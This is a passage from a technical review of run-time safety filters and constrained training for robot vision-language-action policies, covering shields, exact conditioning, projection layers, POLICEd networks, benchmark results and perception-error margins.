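| Spatial | 75.5 / 73.3 | 76.5 / 76.8 |
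| Goal | 81.5 / 75.3 | 88.3 / 87.3 |
| Object | 74.8 / 80.3 | 84.0 / 85.8 |
| Long | 79.6 / 43.8 | 82.5 / 76.8 |
| Average | 77.9 / 68.1 | 82.8 / 81.6 |

The largest gain is in task success on the Long tasks, where the arm passes the obstacles repeatedly. English and colleagues attribute it to the policy adapting to each correction, so that the arm drifts less far from familiar motions. This fits what Hu and colleagues saw with AEGIS, but some of the gain may come from two differences in the test conditions. The new method received the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS figures match those that Hu and colleagues obtained with cameras. The robot also seems to have had more time with the new method, since its Object episodes averaged 306 steps and Hu and colleagues had ended theirs after 300.

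The method protects only the gripper and treats each obstacle as a sphere. In one Object scenario, it avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suspect that the simplified shapes left too little clearance.

*ActSafeGuard* (2026) also acts on every update inside the decoder, but enforces limits on position, speed and workspace. It uses a direct formula to scale each update along a line so that it falls within the limits, without searching for the nearest allowed point. The policy is trained with the same operation.

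A correction inside the decoder may have to satisfy many conditions at once, one for each obstacle. *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* merges them into a single smooth function. The usual formula is −log(e^(−h₁) + e^(−h₂) + …), where each h is the margin for one obstacle. The result is slightly below the smallest margin. For example, margins of 3 and 5 cm give 2.87 cm. One condition on this number then covers all the obstacles, but is slightly more cautious than separate conditions would be.

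Guidance and barriers require the constraint to be a function with a gradient, and projection and CS-Pi require a way to find the nearest safe chunk. Some constraints are available only as a test that an action passes or fails, such as a run in a simulator. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) proposes a safeguard for flow policies that requires only the results of such tests.

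## Can a permitted action still lead to a dead end?

A robot can obey its rule at every step and still reach a dead end, a state from which it cannot finish the task safely. For example, a robot under a "never return" rule might leave the kitchen without the mug it was sent to fetch. Leaving breaks no rule, but the robot must then either fail the task or break the rule by going back. Other dead ends are physical. Once a cart moving toward a wall is closer to it than its braking distance, every command leads to a crash. Checking only the next step can miss both kinds of dead end.

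### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that plans ahead for safety using a shield, which is a filter on actions. A program computes the shield in advance from the safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings.

Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

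With 97 litres in the tank, opening the valve passes a one-second check, because the level can rise to 99 at most. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 103. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of maximum inflow from 93 bring the level to 99.

The program finds this limit by treating the problem as a safety game. The controller chooses the actions, and the environment chooses everything that the model leaves open, such as the exact flow. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual solution, which works backwards:

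1. The program puts every state that breaks the rule into a set of dangerous states.
2. It adds each state in which, whatever the controller does, the environment has a move that leads into the set.
3. It repeats step 2 until there is nothing left to add.
4. The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, the shield permits only the actions whose every possible outcome stays in the region.

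The tank game has 602 states, which combine the water level with the recent history of the valve. Most are in the winning region.

A robot in the winning region always has a permitted action, because otherwise step 2 would have removed its state. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the model allows events after which the robot could no longer avoid a violation. The shield can mask unsafe actions or replace them. If the policy ranks its actions, the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one.

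Planning for the worst case can leave a shield with no action to permit. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, which cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft fly erratically enough. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold. The number of steps must be limited because even a tiny risk per step makes a violation nearly certain over unlimited time.

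A probabilistic shield also has to account for risks the robot has already taken. Suppose the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%, and at each step the robot can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk. Taking the risky action once stays within the limit. But a shield that doesn't track earlier choices would permit it at every step, and taking it four times brings the total risk to about 34%.

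### Why shields don't scale to robot arms

According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. A model that distinguishes 100 positions for each joint of a seven-joint arm has 100^7, or 100 trillion, states, even before it includes the joints' speeds or any object on the table.

Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. The tank's shield doesn't need to track how much energy the heater uses. There is less to leave out for a robot arm, because the forearm's speed and position both affect whether a wine glass is safe. Engineers can also split the model into parts and compute the shields in parallel, as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) proposes. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*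 (2026) automates the whole process, but its demonstrations are still small grid worlds.

A shield also doesn't ensure that the robot finishes its task. If the rule covers only safety, the shield will let the robot leave the kitchen without the mug, because staying outside for ever is safe. An engineer could add "deliver the mug within ten minutes" to the rule, but then the shield's model must also describe mugs, kitchens and everything else the task involves. Nobody has such a model for a VLA that accepts any instruction in words.

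### Masking against exact conditioning

The alternative is to estimate how likely the policy is to finish safely after each action. Suppose a policy gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, and both pass the check on the next step. If the policy then continues as usual, it finishes safely with probability 0.1 after A and probability 1 after B.

A mask on the next step has nothing to remove, so it leaves the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. Exact conditioning is the ideal restricted policy for whole action sequences, which here keeps only those that finish safely. To apply it one step at a time, a program multiplies each action's probability by h, the probability of a safe finish after that action, and rescales:

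q(a) = p(a) · h(a) / Σ_b p(b) · h(b)

For A, the product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For B, it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Dividing by the sum, 0.19, gives about 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B.

If the robot follows its normal policy afterwards, it finishes safely 19% of the time with the mask and 57% of the time with the corrected choice. The formula still picks A almost half the time because some of the sequences that start with A are safe. Applying the formula at every later step would select those sequences, and the robot would always finish safely, as long as only its own choices determine the outcome.

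*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on language models, identifies this formula as a version of Doob's h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event. A perfect mask for text replaces every positive h with 1, so it treats a token that almost always leads to trouble the same as one that never does.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed how much this can distort a language model's output. Their grammar accepts 17 five-digit binary strings: 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1. They asked a model for a binary string ending in 1, which it normally produces about 90% of the time. With the mask, it did so only 30% of the time. The mask allows either digit at the start, and the model picks 0 about half the time, after which the only valid string is 00000, which ends in 0.

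The distortion occurs with the same grammar even without a prompt. If a model gives every five-digit string the same probability, each of the 17 valid strings should come up about 6% of the time, but a step-by-step mask produces 00000 half the time. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) also works through the equal-probability case.

There is no shortcut for calculating h exactly, because a neural network's next probability can depend on every earlier token. Park, Wang and colleagues estimate h by repeated sampling. Their algorithm starts with the ordinary mask and, after each sample, subtracts the probability it has found to lead to invalid strings. The estimates converge to the exact values, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), they can take thousands of samples to start converging.

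A robot can't take back a thousand bad movements as easily as a language model can discard a thousand bad strings, so the robot would have to do its sampling in a simulator. What happens next also depends on the world, not just on the robot's own actions.

### Feasible-future decoding

Nguyen and colleagues apply exact conditioning to VLAs in a method called feasible-future decoding, which multiplies each action's probability by its feasible-future mass. In its simplest form, this mass is h, the probability that the policy will complete the task within its safety budget after that action. The full version also weights each safe continuation by its rewards and costs.

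The feasible-future mass depends on the robot's actual policy and the expected behaviour of the environment, whereas the winning region that a shield computes depends on what the best possible controller could do in the worst possible environment. If the mass is zero, the robot's policy will not finish safely, although another controller might.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the factor with four actions:

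| Action | Original policy | Mask on next step | Safe finish afterwards | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe step into a dead end | 30% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe step, finish unlikely | 7% | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| Safe step, finish certain | 4% | 9% | 100% | 67% |

Masking the shortcut more than doubles the probability of the dead end, because the probabilities of all the remaining actions rise in proportion. A next-step check can therefore make a dead end more likely than having no check.

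In practice, the robot can't calculate the mass. Nguyen and colleagues derive a number of simulated futures that is enough to identify the best action reliably. With three candidates, a 10% chance of a safe finish after the least promising viable one, a clear winner (ahead by a factor of 2.7) and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 4,900 futures per candidate. Their main decoder, VICS-G, simulates none and uses a cheap proxy:

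1. The policy samples an action, and a gate decides whether to intervene. It does so if the action repeats one that has just failed or caused a collision, ends the task too early, or breaks an explicit prohibition. Otherwise the robot executes the action.
2. If the gate intervenes, a program gathers the sampled action and the 12 most likely ones. It drops those that are far less likely than the top action or that fail simple safety and task checks.
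3. The program scores each remaining action by adding its log-probability, a local safety score and a small correction for the future.
4. The robot executes the action with the highest score, provided that it passes a final check.

Recent costs, failures and repeated moves lower the local safety score. To correct for the future, the program starts with a fixed number for each type of movement, such as 0.35 for a turn and −0.10 for backing up. It then subtracts 2.4 for each time the same action appears among the last five, and another 0.75 if the action has just failed or caused a collision. It multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds it to the score.

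In effect, the proxy treats repetition as a sign that the robot is stuck. That is sensible when a robot keeps driving into a table leg, but it gives no warning when the robot is about to leave the kitchen without the mug. The gate also accepts any dead end that doesn't look like a repeated failure or a premature finish. Even when the gate intervenes, the correction can divide an action's weight by at most about 3.6, whereas the exact correction would reduce a dead end's weight to zero.

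### Results on Safety-CHORES

Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G on the three tasks of the Safety-CHORES benchmark, each with an ordinary policy and a safety-trained one. They compared it with their adaptation of SafeDec's soft decoding. The table shows the change in task success, in percentage points, and the reduction in mean safety cost, both relative to the policy alone. Each setting had 160 to 200 episodes.

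| Task and policy | Success, policy alone | VICS-G: success / cost cut | Adapted soft decoding: success / cost cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, ordinary | 89.4% | 0.0 / 1.9% | −11.9 / 43.8% |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 92.5% | +0.6 / 14.1% | −7.5 / 36.0% |
| Find, ordinary | 78.0% | −2.5 / 57.5% | −10.5 / 88.3% |
| Find, safety-trained | 85.0% | 0.0 / 23.7% | −3.5 / 77.2% |
| Fetch, ordinary | 48.8% | +2.3 / 28.4% | −18.0 / 80.3% |
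| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0% | −1.2 / 13.3% | −20.3 / 49.7% |

VICS-G's success rate stayed within 2.5 points of the policy's in every setting. The adapted soft decoder reduced the cost more than VICS-G in all six settings, but it also lowered task success each time. For example, in one episode a robot looking for an apple got stuck. The policy alone repeated failed forward moves and reached a cost of 23 without finding the apple. The soft decoder ended the episode early at a cost of 3. VICS-G turned and backed away, then reached the apple at a cost of 11.

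These results don't show that the correction for the future helps. Nguyen and colleagues reran VICS-G with only the correction switched off. The correction lowered mean cost in four of six settings, but every cost difference was small enough to be chance. When the ordinary policy had to find an object, the correction reduced success by 3 points. VICS-G and the soft decoder use the same local safety score, so VICS-G's smaller losses probably come mostly from its gate and filters, which intervene only when something has visibly gone wrong.

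Reducing harm also didn't lead to many more safely completed tasks. In a separate test of the safety-trained policy on 172 fetching tasks, the policy alone safely completed 53, VICS-G 55 and the soft decoder 44. VICS-G mostly reduced harm in episodes that still contained some.

A further version, VICS-R, does simulate the future. Once per episode, within the first 16 steps, it runs four continuations for each of up to three actions and picks the action that most often leads to finishing the task without any safety cost. In a modified simulator, this raised safe success from 48 to 52 of 172 tasks, which could easily be chance. It was a weak test of the idea, since the theory may require thousands of continuations rather than four.

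### When no action is admissible

A robot can run out of permitted actions because the world no longer matches its model or because its rules conflict. For example, one rule may forbid touching the walls and another may forbid returning to any place visited in the last 100 steps. A robot that reaches the end of a blind alley then cannot move without breaking one of these rules.

Stopping is the obvious response and works well for an arm alone at a table, but in other situations it can itself cause harm or break a rule. If the water tank is nearly empty, leaving the valve closed lets it run dry. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and an arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against the table keeps pressing. A robot that stands still will also miss any deadline in its rule. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*,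 warn that a default safe action is not always available in complex and changing surroundings.

Another option is a backup controller, as in the Simplex design behind the filter that Kapoor and colleagues tested. It must take over while it can still keep the robot safe. For example, the cart approaching a wall at 1 metre per second needs 25 cm to stop. At ten commands per second, it travels another 10 cm between commands, so the backup has to take over at 35 cm from the wall. At 30 cm, one more step forward would still pass a collision check but leave only 20 cm for braking.

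A backup controller can also replace a full safety game, as the second policy does in Yüksel and Aksaray's mask for deadlines. The program then follows one controller from a few states instead of searching all of them, but the resulting mask is stricter. The default action in the SafeDec comparison, turning in place, is a weaker kind of backup. It can't break the rule immediately, but it doesn't guarantee that a safe action will be available at the next step.

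Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements, where possible, when no safe action exists. Engineers should decide in advance which requirement to relax first. For example, an arm might first give up its 5 cm margin from a glass, and touch the glass only to avoid touching a person. The WBAG filter also relaxes its conditions when necessary.

Some systems execute the policy's original action when they can't find a permitted one. Agarwal's arm shield does this when its quadratic program has no solution. Its formal guarantee assumes that a solution always exists, so Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions only as an experimental result. VICS-G also executes the policy's own action if no candidate passes its filters. Executing the original action can sometimes free a stuck robot, but it is a poor default near people.

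Ideally, engineers find out before deployment whether the robot can run out of permitted actions. Kim, Corsi and colleagues developed a program that checks this for continuous commands. It tests whether, for every possible sensor reading and every history without a violation, at least one action satisfies all the rules. If not, engineers have to change the rules or the robot. The check can include rules about the past, such as a ban on revisiting a region within a set time, so it could reveal the conflict in the blind alley before the robot drove into it. The researchers applied it to a wheeled robot that navigates unknown spaces with a laser scanner. Without a shield, this robot reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. The check is proven to give a definite answer only if the robot's motion is deterministic and rules about the past have a finite time limit.

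## Should the policy be trained with the constraint in place?

Engineers can combine a constraint with training in three ways. They can train the policy without the constraint and add it only at run time, as in most of the methods described so far. They can apply it both during training and at run time, so that the policy learns while its actions are constrained. Or they can train the policy to avoid violations and still add the constraint at run time.

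A run-time restriction can be added to a finished policy, and new rules need no retraining. But its corrections can put the robot in situations its training never covered, as probably happened with AEGIS on the Long tasks. Training with the restriction active lets the policy practise in those situations and protects the robot while it learns by trial and error. It also complicates learning, because the robot's actions can differ from those the policy proposes. For rules that engineers know in advance, the evidence, though thin, favours training the policy to avoid violations and keeping the restriction as well. Kim and colleagues list the limited evidence for safety at the policy stage among the field's persistent gaps.

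### Many proposals, one executed action

Suppose a policy is trained by reinforcement learning with Dalal's projection layer in place. In the earlier numerical example, the layer changed the proposal (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2). It would also change (0.6, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2). The robot moves the same way in all three cases and earns the same reward, so the reward does not favor any of these proposals over the others. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

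A policy trained this way may keep proposing unsafe actions and rely on the layer to correct them. If the camera then misses the wine glass, the layer won't correct the unsafe action and the robot will execute it.

Aliasing can also keep a policy from finding better safe actions. If the best action is (0.2, 0.2), a policy that proposes 0.8 for the first coordinate gains nothing by trying 0.7, because the robot executes 0.4 either way.

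The formula for the half-space shows why. When the proposal a₀ breaks the limit, the layer outputs

a = a₀ − g · (c + g · a₀ − C) / (g · g)

If training shifts the proposal by a small step v, the output shifts by

v − g · (g · v) / (g · g)

The second term removes the part of v that points along g, which is perpendicular to the constraint boundary. A step entirely along g, v = t·g, therefore gives t·g − t·g = 0. In the example, g is (0.5, 0), so changing the proposal by (−0.1, 0.05) changes the executed action by only (0, 0.05).

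Training adjusts the policy's parameters by following the gradient of the expected reward. By the chain rule, that gradient passes through the same formula and loses its component along g. At a corner, where two limits fix both coordinates of the action, the whole gradient becomes zero.

### Differentiating through the correction

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training behind a projection layer. One treats the layer as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm receives only proposals and rewards. The algorithm usually also trains a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward of each action. A perfect critic would give all aliased proposals the same value and provide no gradient along the normal, but a real critic's errors can leave a slope that helps the policy learn.

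The other way makes the layer the last part of the policy network and differentiates through it. This requires the derivative of the solution to an optimisation problem, which a differentiable optimisation layer provides. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) built OptLayer, an early example for robots. Markgraf and colleagues used cvxpylayers, a general tool published by Agrawal, Amos and colleagues in 2019.

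Such a layer first solves for the nearest allowed action. To find the derivative, it uses the conditions that any solution must satisfy. For one active limit, these are

a − a₀ + λg = 0

c + g · a = C

If a₀ changes by v, then a and λ must change so that both equations still hold. The second equation allows a to move only along the boundary, and solving the pair gives the same formula as before. The method also works for many limits at once, where no simple formula exists. But the derivative is exact, so it is still zero along the normal.

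Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether training treats the layer as part of the environment or differentiates through it. For some algorithms with random policies, even the training updates are identical. The approaches differ for policies that output a single definite action, which the researchers tested on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point past obstacles, and managing a building's temperature and electricity costs. Treating the layer as part of the environment worked clearly better on all but the pendulum, where differentiating through it worked slightly better. Several training runs that differentiated through the layer never converged.

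The usual remedy is a penalty for the size of the correction:

penalty = w · ‖a₀ − a‖²

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.16 for proposing (0.8, 0.2) and 0.04 for proposing (0.6, 0.2), so training now pushes the policy towards the allowed set. If the layer is part of the environment, engineers subtract the penalty from the reward, and the critic learns to include future penalties in its value estimates.

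When the policy is trained by differentiating through the layer, adding a penalty to the reward does not restore the lost gradient. Some researchers therefore add the penalty directly to the training loss. This penalty does not account for later consequences, and its gradient shrinks to zero at the constraint boundary, so it cannot move a proposed action further inside. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict future penalties from the uncorrected proposals, so its gradient reaches the policy without passing through the layer.

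These remedies fixed the convergence problems. On every task, at least one of them made the differentiated layer match or beat the environment approach with penalties. The second critic worked better on three tasks, and the direct loss worked better on the obstacle task, where the best path runs close to the boundary. But differentiating through the layer took 3 to 12 times as much computation, so it is sensible to start with the environment approach and a penalty.

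### An earlier comparison of masking, replacement and projection

The penalty had already proved useful in a 2022 study by Krasowski and colleagues, the first to compare masking, replacement and projection on the same two control benchmarks. The tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each of the five learning set-ups had ten training runs.

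All three methods prevented every violation, while the unrestricted policies still committed some after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Replacement substituted a random safe action for each unsafe one, which made the policy try a wide range of safe actions.

Krasowski and colleagues also varied what the algorithm recorded after a correction: the policy's proposal, the proposal with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action. Recording only the penalised proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and it beat the average of the unrestricted policies. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, perhaps because replacement's random substitute is less likely to resemble an action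 the policy would have chosen.

Their masking method for continuous actions scales the range of proposals to fit the allowed range. If proposals run from −1 to 1 and the allowed range is −0.4 to 0.4, it multiplies each proposal by 0.4. Different proposals then lead to different actions, so there is no aliasing. But the two ranges must have the same centre. If actions from −1 to 0.4 are safe, the method still uses only −0.4 to 0.4, leaving the safe actions below −0.4 unused. It did well on the pendulum and had mixed results on the quadrotor.

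Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection's optimisation problem without a solution. Repeatedly moving actions to the constraint boundary also reduced the number of safe actions at the next step, and the policy could quickly end up with very few.

The success of replacement probably doesn't carry over to VLAs. Markgraf and colleagues point out that in both balancing tasks the safe set surrounds the target position, so staying safe also helps with the task. A random safe movement is much less useful to an arm that must put a cup on a coaster. In the SafeDec experiments, a hard mask reduced the task success of already trained navigation policies less than a replacement filter did.

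### Building the constraint into the network

A network can also satisfy a constraint without any correction. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, train a policy that moves away from a forbidden region whenever it gets close. The region must have a flat boundary, described by one linear inequality. The method works as follows:

1. An engineer marks a buffer, a strip in front of the boundary that is too wide for the robot to cross in one time step.
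2. The training method forces the network to be affine inside the buffer, which means that its output there is a linear function of the state plus a constant.
3. Training continues until the policy moves the robot away from the boundary at every corner of the buffer.

Checking the corners is enough because every point in the buffer is a weighted average of the corners, and an affine function preserves weighted averages. If the robot's speeds towards the boundary at four corners are −0.1, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, its speed anywhere between them is also negative. Real motion is not exactly affine, so the corner speeds must be negative by a margin that covers the error.

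The second step relies on the fact that common networks consist of many affine pieces. An algorithm called POLICE adds a constant to each layer so that the whole buffer falls within one piece. After training, these constants merge with the network's ordinary ones, so the policy runs as fast as it would without them.

In one demonstration, a point robot has to reach a target behind a wall, which is at height 0.7. The robot moves at most 0.1 per step, so the buffer covers heights from 0.6 to 0.7. The policy pushes the robot back down when it is inside the buffer, and the robot has to go around the wall's open end.

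Bouvier and colleagues also trained a POLICEd network and an ordinary one on an inverted pendulum, using the same procedure and penalties. Both learned to keep the pendulum upright, but only the POLICEd network came to satisfy the safety condition throughout the buffer, so the affine structure improved safety beyond what the penalties achieved alone.

The guarantee assumes that the robot's motion is deterministic, that training meets the condition at every corner, and that the command directly affects how fast the robot approaches the boundary. The last assumption fails for the cart that brakes before a wall. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extends the method to such cases by using the affine region to slow the system down, and demonstrates it on a pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

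Neither version suits a VLA. A box-shaped buffer for the angles and speeds of a seven-joint arm has 2^14 (16,384) corners, and one defined on camera images would have far more. The region around a wine glass also isn't flat on one side. Engineers would have to retrain the policy whenever someone moved the glass.

### Safety training with masking on top

For VLAs, researchers have instead combined safety training with a separate restriction. SafeVLA, a method by Zhang and colleagues, trains a policy by reinforcement learning with explicit limits on safety costs. Li and colleagues describe its objective as a constrained Markov decision process:

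maximise E[Σ γ^t · r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t · c_j,t] ≤ d_j for every cost j

Here r is the task reward, c_j is a safety cost such as damage to fragile objects, and d_j is its budget. The factor γ gives later events less weight, and E is the average over episodes. Because the budget limits only this average, a policy can stay within a budget of 1 even if one episode in ten has a safety cost of 10 and the rest have none.

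SafeVLA's training also provokes unsafe behaviour so that the policy can learn from it. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves constrained training into a video world model, a network that predicts what the camera would see after each action. The policy can learn from predicted collisions instead of real ones.

Kapoor and colleagues tested SafeDec's masking on the Safety-CHORES benchmark with two policies: SafeVLA and Flare, which had no safety training. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), the benchmark's hazards include corners, blind spots, fragile collections and dangerous equipment, but Kapoor and colleagues wrote rules only for fragile and dangerous objects.

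| Policy | Safety cost | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.205 | 86.5% |
| SafeVLA with hard mask | 0.015 | 82.0% |
| SafeVLA with soft decoding | 0.060 | 86.0% |
| Flare | 0.192 | 82.0% |
| Flare with hard mask | 0.115 | 84.0% |
| Flare with soft decoding | 0.155 | 79.0% |

The hard mask cut SafeVLA's safety cost by 93% and lowered its success rate by 4.5 percentage points. If each figure comes from 200 episodes, as in the main SafeDec experiments, the drop in success is only nine episodes and could be chance. Soft decoding cut the safety cost by 71% and left success almost unchanged.

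SafeVLA was no safer than Flare on these two hazards without masking, but it was much safer than Flare with the hard mask, which cut Flare's safety cost by only 40%. Safety training may therefore make a policy easier to restrict, though the two policies also differ in other ways. The cost that remains under a hard mask suggests that the benchmark counts some events that the written rules or the motion model miss.

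The small loss of success may be specific to this test, since Nguyen and colleagues saw larger losses when they adapted soft decoding to safety-trained policies on the same benchmark.

Kapoor and colleagues also point out that SafeVLA learns only the rules built into its training, so its safety does not extend to new rules.

### Fine-tuning on collision-free demonstrations

A policy can also learn to avoid collisions by imitation. This avoids action aliasing because the policy copies actions that need no correction. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. For each task, a person marked a few key gripper positions, and a motion planner computed paths that kept the arm and any held object clear of obstacles. People then screened the results.

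π0.5 was the best policy overall. The table shows how often it succeeded safely, since any violation ended the episode as a failure. The hardest level was not in the training data and included new objects, positions or wordings.

| Group of tasks | Basic | Varied or moving | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects by a safe part | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Interacting with a person | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
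| Avoiding obstacles on a table | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Avoiding objects held by a hand | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |

Results varied widely between policies trained on the same data. OpenVLA did not exceed 22% at any level, but its variant OpenVLA-OFT beat π0.5 in three of the twelve settings, including the varied grasping tasks (79.3% against 59.3%). π0.5 seems to have learned more than a fixed detour from the demonstrations, because the arm moved straight to its target when the researchers removed the obstacles from the table.

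More data brought only modest gains. On the hardest level of avoiding hand-held objects, increasing the demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 raised success from 48.9% to 51.3% and lowered collisions from 12.7% to 10.0%. With the benchmark's usual 150 trials, that is four fewer episodes with a collision. A motion planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded in 87.0% of trials without a collision.

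π0.5 also collided more often when objects stood in new places. On the basic obstacle tasks, changing the layout raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%.

A run-time filter might prevent many of these collisions, but Cui and colleagues tested the policies without one. A filter would help less with failures that involved no collision, which were more common and made up about 39% of trials on the hardest hand-held tasks. In these failures, the arm often stopped too cautiously, moved back and forth until time ran out, or reached for the wrong object.

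## How accurate must the model of the robot and scene be?

All of these methods check a predicted state against a rule, so an error in the prediction directly affects which action the robot chooses. For example, the arm that carries a cup past a wine glass may move further than the model predicts. The glass may be wider than its modelled shape or stand a few centimetres from its estimated position, and the estimate may be out of date by the time the motors act on it. If engineers know how large each error can get, they can cover it with a safety margin, but margins use up space that the task may need.

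### Errors in predicted motion

In the worked example for Dalal's safety layer, the signal was 0.3, the limit was 0.5 and the estimated sensitivity to the first coordinate of the action was 0.5, so the layer cut that coordinate from 0.8 to 0.4. If the true sensitivity is 0.8, the signal rises to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.62 and exceeds the limit, even though the layer solved its equation correctly. The layer also fails to correct some unsafe actions. If the proposed coordinate is 0.35, the layer predicts a signal of 0.475 and leaves the action unchanged, but the signal actually reaches 0.58.

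Suppose engineers know that the sensitivity is at most 0.8. They can then require 0.3 + 0.8a ≤ 0.5, which limits the coordinate a to 0.25 and is safe for any sensitivity between 0 and 0.8. If the sensitivity is actually 0.5, the signal reaches only 0.425, and the robot moves less than two-thirds as far as it safely could. The margin is (0.8 − 0.5)a = 0.3a, so larger movements need larger margins.

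Kapoor and colleagues tested SafeDec with an inaccurate motion model. They added random errors of 1 cm to each step (5% of a normal step) and 1 degree to each turn (3.3% of a normal turn). Rule satisfaction fell only slightly for all three navigation policies, with both the hard mask and soft decoding. But random errors push the robot one way about as often as the other, so they partly cancel out. The method also relies on a separate module to locate the robot accurately, and an error there would shift every prediction.

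A constant error does more harm when a method predicts far ahead. In the earlier example of a mask for deadlines, a robot 8 metres from its charger needed 40 steps of 20 cm, and the mask let it delay until 41 steps remained. If the wheels slip and each step covers only 19 cm, the robot needs 43 steps and misses the deadline, even though every action passed the check.

Robot arms have another source of motion error. Park and colleagues point out that their filter, KNOWS, computes a safe movement for the gripper, which a separate controller then converts into joint movements. If the controller doesn't follow the command accurately, the gripper may hit an obstacle.

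### A margin for position and delay

The simplest margin follows from two inequalities. Let d̂ be the estimated distance to the glass and d the true distance. If the estimate is never wrong by more than e, then d was at least d̂ − e when the camera took the picture. If the command takes effect τ seconds later, and the gap closes at no more than v, the gap shrinks by at most vτ in the meantime. So

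d ≥ d̂ − e − vτ

and the arm is certain not to touch the glass if d̂ is greater than e + vτ. With an error of up to 2 cm, a closing speed of 30 cm per second and a delay of a tenth of a second, the estimated distance must exceed 2 + 3 = 5 cm. If the rule itself demands 5 cm of clearance, the estimate must be at least 10 cm.

The speed v must include the glass's movement as well as the arm's. If the modelled shape may be smaller than the real one, the margin must also cover that possible difference. Such margins quickly rule out routes. With a 10 cm margin on each side, a cup 8 cm wide can pass between two glasses only if they stand at least 28 cm apart.

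Delay can also be longest when it matters most. While the arm hides an object from the camera, KNOWS keeps using the object's last known position, so the estimate keeps getting older.

### Measurement-robust barrier functions

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, built a margin for estimation error into the barrier condition. An ordinary control barrier function limits how fast the arm may approach the glass, but it assumes that the controller has the true state x. Here the controller has only an estimate x̂, which is wrong by at most ε. The condition becomes

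∇h · (f(x̂) + G(x̂)u) − ε · (K₁ + K₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The constants K₁ and K₂ bound how quickly the terms of the original condition can change with the state. Multiplying them by ε bounds how much the estimation error can distort the condition. If a controller always satisfies the stricter version, the true state stays in the safe set.

Suppose the arm moves straight towards the glass with α(h) = 2h and an estimated 10 cm to spare. The ordinary condition allows up to 20 cm per second. Here K₁ is 2 and K₂ is zero, so an error of up to 2 cm lowers the limit to 16 cm per second. Subtracting 2 cm from the estimated distance gives the same limit. K₂ matters when the error also affects the direction of the glass. If the glass is beside the arm, a shift of 2 cm changes which movements count as approaching it, and this effect grows with the commanded speed.

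If ε is too large, no command satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues therefore turn the problem round and calculate how much error each state can tolerate. For a camera system that learns to estimate the state from labelled images, they model the error as

error ≤ Lγ + σ / √n

where n is the number of training images taken within a distance γ of the current state, and L and σ are constants. Four times as many nearby images halve the second term. Engineers should thus collect the most images in the states that tolerate the least error.

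In a simulated test, a Segway had to keep its tilt within a safe range. When the measured tilt was off by a constant 0.2, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 images estimated the position and tilt. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

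The theorem requires a bound that holds in every state the robot may visit. Perception research usually reports something weaker, and Dean and colleagues note that machine learning analyses favour average errors. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the median error in the obstacle's estimated centre was 20.8 mm, so a margin of that size would be too small for half of the estimates. Even a margin that covers 99% of readings fails about once every five seconds if the filter takes 20 readings per second and their errors are independent.

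### AEGIS's theorem and its collisions

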